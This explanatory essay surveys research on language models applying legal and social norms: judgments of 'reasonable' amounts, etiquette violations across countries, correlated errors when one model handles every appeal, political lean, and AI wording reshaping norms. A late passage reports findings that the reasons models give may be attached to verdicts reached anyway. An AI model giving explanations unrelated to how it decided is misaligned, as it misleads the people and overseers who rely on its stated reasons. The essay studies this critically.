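"Reasonable" is probably the most common standard in law, and no official number defines it. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord should give before entering to make repairs. They asked about 250 people the same questions, and another 250 or so for the ideal amount. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human ones. Where the two differed most, the models' answers tended to favor governments and companies.

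| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety | 15% | 5% |

Some of this may reflect legal knowledge rather than sympathy for the authorities. American law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final deportation order, and many states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice, which is what nearly every model answered. If so, the models treated a question about a standard as a question about a rule, while people who didn't know the rule had to think about what would be fair.

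The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Both groups were asked what a city could charge for a permit to demonstrate in a park. At least half of the models' answers were exactly $50, while the typical person's answer was $75 away from the human median. Across all the questions, the models' pattern of answers was slightly closer to that of people who were white, male, older or more educated. Patel and colleagues describe these differences as modest.

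The study's questions gave no circumstances, so it did not test whether language models can take them into account, which they are supposed to do well. A landlord whose tenant's ceiling is leaking needs less than 24 hours, and a model would very likely see that if somebody mentioned the leak. Studies with actual legal texts have been less encouraging. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found models' interpretations unstable and poorly matched to people's, though newer models have since overtaken the ones it assessed.

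### Manners in other countries

The appropriateness theory predicts that a model will do best where it has seen the most examples. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) offer a rough test of this in *Cultural Compass*. They took etiquette norms from an existing collection covering many countries and generated 40 prompts for each. Some prompts challenged the norm, some implicitly depended on it, and some were unrelated to it. They also distinguished norms between people, such as when to arrive at a dinner, from norms for the conversation with the AI, such as not prying into the user's finances. A second language model then picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another pass checked the replies for violations.

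| Share of replies that broke a norm | Between people, no country named | Between people, country named | Toward the user, no country named | Toward the user, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

All three models did better with Western countries such as Sweden and New Zealand than with China or South Korea, as the theory would predict for models trained largely on English. Naming the country helped only Gemini much and made Claude slightly worse, so a user in Seoul can't count on fixing the problem by saying where she is.

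The differences between models are larger than the effect of naming the country, which suggests that much depends on how each company trains its model. But the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Cheng and colleagues had not checked the grading model against human experts. If the grading model overlooks the same things as the tested models, it will miss violations that people in Seoul would notice.

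Under one entry in the collection of norms, guests in Sudan should arrive no more than 10 minutes early and no more than 5 to 10 minutes late. Plenty of Sudanese families must have friends who arrive an hour late without annoying anyone. Somebody had already turned a loose custom into a time limit before any model received it, so a model that scored perfectly would follow the entry, which may not be what the family expects.

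### One reader for every branch

Suppose a thousand libraries adopt the same model to interpret their rule on quiet. Each used to have a librarian with her own idea of quiet, and a student who found one too strict could try another library. Now every library reads the rule the same way, so readers are treated equally, but any misreading is repeated in all of them. Anthropic's constitution acknowledges that because copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

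Appeals are likely to correct fewer mistakes when the same model hears them all. If every decision-maker wrongly rejects one valid claim in ten, and a claimant with a valid claim can appeal twice, her chance of losing three independent decisions is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the same model makes all three decisions from the same file, it is likely to repeat its first one, and her chance of losing all three stays close to one in ten. Human officials also share training and prejudices, so their figure would lie somewhere in between.

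Using several models would help, because their interpretations differ. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) reports that when language models turned ten provisions of European Union law into code, some of the differences between the nine versions matched controversies among legal commentators. An appeal to a different company's model might at least show the claimant that her case was arguable.

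The choice of model can also bring in a political view. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) asked 40 models to vote as a justice would in 1,749 Supreme Court cases and compared them with 16 real justices. GPT 5.4 Mini was among those near the center, while a few small models were more liberal than Justice Jackson. A model told to act as a justice may behave differently when it handles a benefit claim, but an agency that chooses its model on price may also be choosing a political outlook that nobody voted for. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, that private interests shape the models judges would consult.

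Other critics object even to a perfectly accurate average. Judges who ask chatbots what a disputed word means hope for something more objective than their own impression. Dasha Pruss and Jessie Allen reply that these judges are replacing their own decision about what the law is with a prediction of many people's subjective judgments, biases included. The Berkman Klein Center's *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025) summarizes their view that the method is politically illegitimate because it cuts off human discretion. Nobody has to defend an average in public, as a judge must when disagreeing with most people about a word.

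Averaging threatens local norms most. Short, funny answers are popular on most of the internet, but r/AskHistorians deletes them. A language model can follow the local rule if the moderators put it in the prompt, which is a real improvement on a site-wide filter. The model falls back on the average only when it has no other instructions. But each community must then describe how it differs from everyone else, and a community with tacit norms can't fully do that. Its members may only discover what they should have written when the model gets something wrong.

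### When the model's wording comes back

Suppose the library's model outputs warnings with the explanation "sustained conversational noise". The staff copy the phrase onto a sign, and readers start using it in their complaints. After a year, someone who bursts out laughing every few minutes can reply that the noise wasn't sustained, and the librarian half agrees. The norm has shifted even though nobody decided to change it and the model is the same.

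In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) give a general account of this process, which they call recursive semantic normalization. A model generates a formulation, people select it from among others and use it in their own work, and institutions keep it. It then becomes part of the language that everyone else encounters, whether or not any company trains a new model on it. Liapis and Panagopoulos distinguish a regularity, such as a phrase that people often use, from a norm. A regularity becomes a norm under further conditions, roughly when people start to treat departures from it as mistakes. They also insist that researchers subtract the change in language that would have happened anyway.

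The paper presents this as a conceptual argument about what could happen. It cites measurements that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 showed signs of processing by a language model, and that by late that year models had helped to write up to 24% of the text of corporate press releases. Those figures show how much text passes through models, but they don't show whether anyone's standards have changed.

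Some studies come closer. When people wrote with an assistant that researchers had set to favor one side of a debate, their arguments and the opinions they later reported shifted toward that side. In another experiment, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles. A preprint reports that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT's release. Most of the experiments cover a single session, and none of the studies tests whether people now expect different conduct from each other.

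The best evidence that a machine can change a norm between people, and that the change can persist after the machine is switched off, comes from a driving experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023). *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes how pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and repeatedly had to work out who would give way. Drivers without automatic steering tended to develop a habit of returning each other's concessions. Drivers with automatic steering didn't, even after the researchers switched it off. Automatic braking, which left drivers to choose whether to swerve, did not prevent this habit and made people more willing to give way.

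The study used no language model, and its norm was only a few minutes old, but the result is a reason to examine what people stop doing for themselves. Two readers who used to settle disputes about noise with a glance and an apology may lose the habit if a model settles them instead, even if its verdicts are good.

### Reasons that are easy to produce

The alarm came with no reasons, and the letters from MiDAS contained hardly any. A language model can send the woman with the suspended card a courteous page that cites the rule, describes the evening and explains why her conduct fell short. This appears to be the legal justification that Hildebrandt asked for and that a line of code could never provide. The woman can see that the library thinks the laughter came from her table, and can dispute this by bringing a friend who was sitting at the next table.

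However, the reasons on the page may have little to do with how the model reached its verdict. Posner warned in his lecture that it isn't clear whether the reasons a model gives led to its decision. Katz and Zamir found that requiring people to give reasons affected their decisions, but requiring models to do so made little difference, as though the models had attached an explanation to a verdict they would have reached anyway.

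Judges' public reasons also differ from how they decide cases, a gap Posner calls "the paradox of the official story". Models learn from those public reasons. A judge's published reasons still constrain her, because lawyers will quote them in the next case and she has to follow them or explain the difference. A model that starts each case afresh isn't constrained by its earlier reasons unless the agency stores them and requires the model to follow them or explain the difference.

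A model does have one advantage over a judge. Anyone with access can have it decide the same case again with no memory of the first decision, which no judge could do. Suppose the letter says that the woman lost her card because the laughter went on for ten minutes. She could have the library resubmit the file with only that figure changed, to two minutes. If the model still suspends the card, the length of the laughter wasn't the reason, and she has found something worth appealing. The test costs almost nothing, but it requires the library's prompt and the exact version of the model, and a company may regard both as confidential.

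The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner wants a person to decide close cases so that others can dispute the decision. This assumes that people will dispute it, and a well-written refusal could discourage them. An agency could test for this by giving a random half of rejected claimants the model's full reasons and the other half a bare refusal, with the same appeal instructions for both, then having independent officials review every file. If the reasons mainly discouraged people with bad claims, they would prevent unnecessary appeals, but if they discouraged people with good claims just as often, they would only make people more likely to accept the agency's mistakes.
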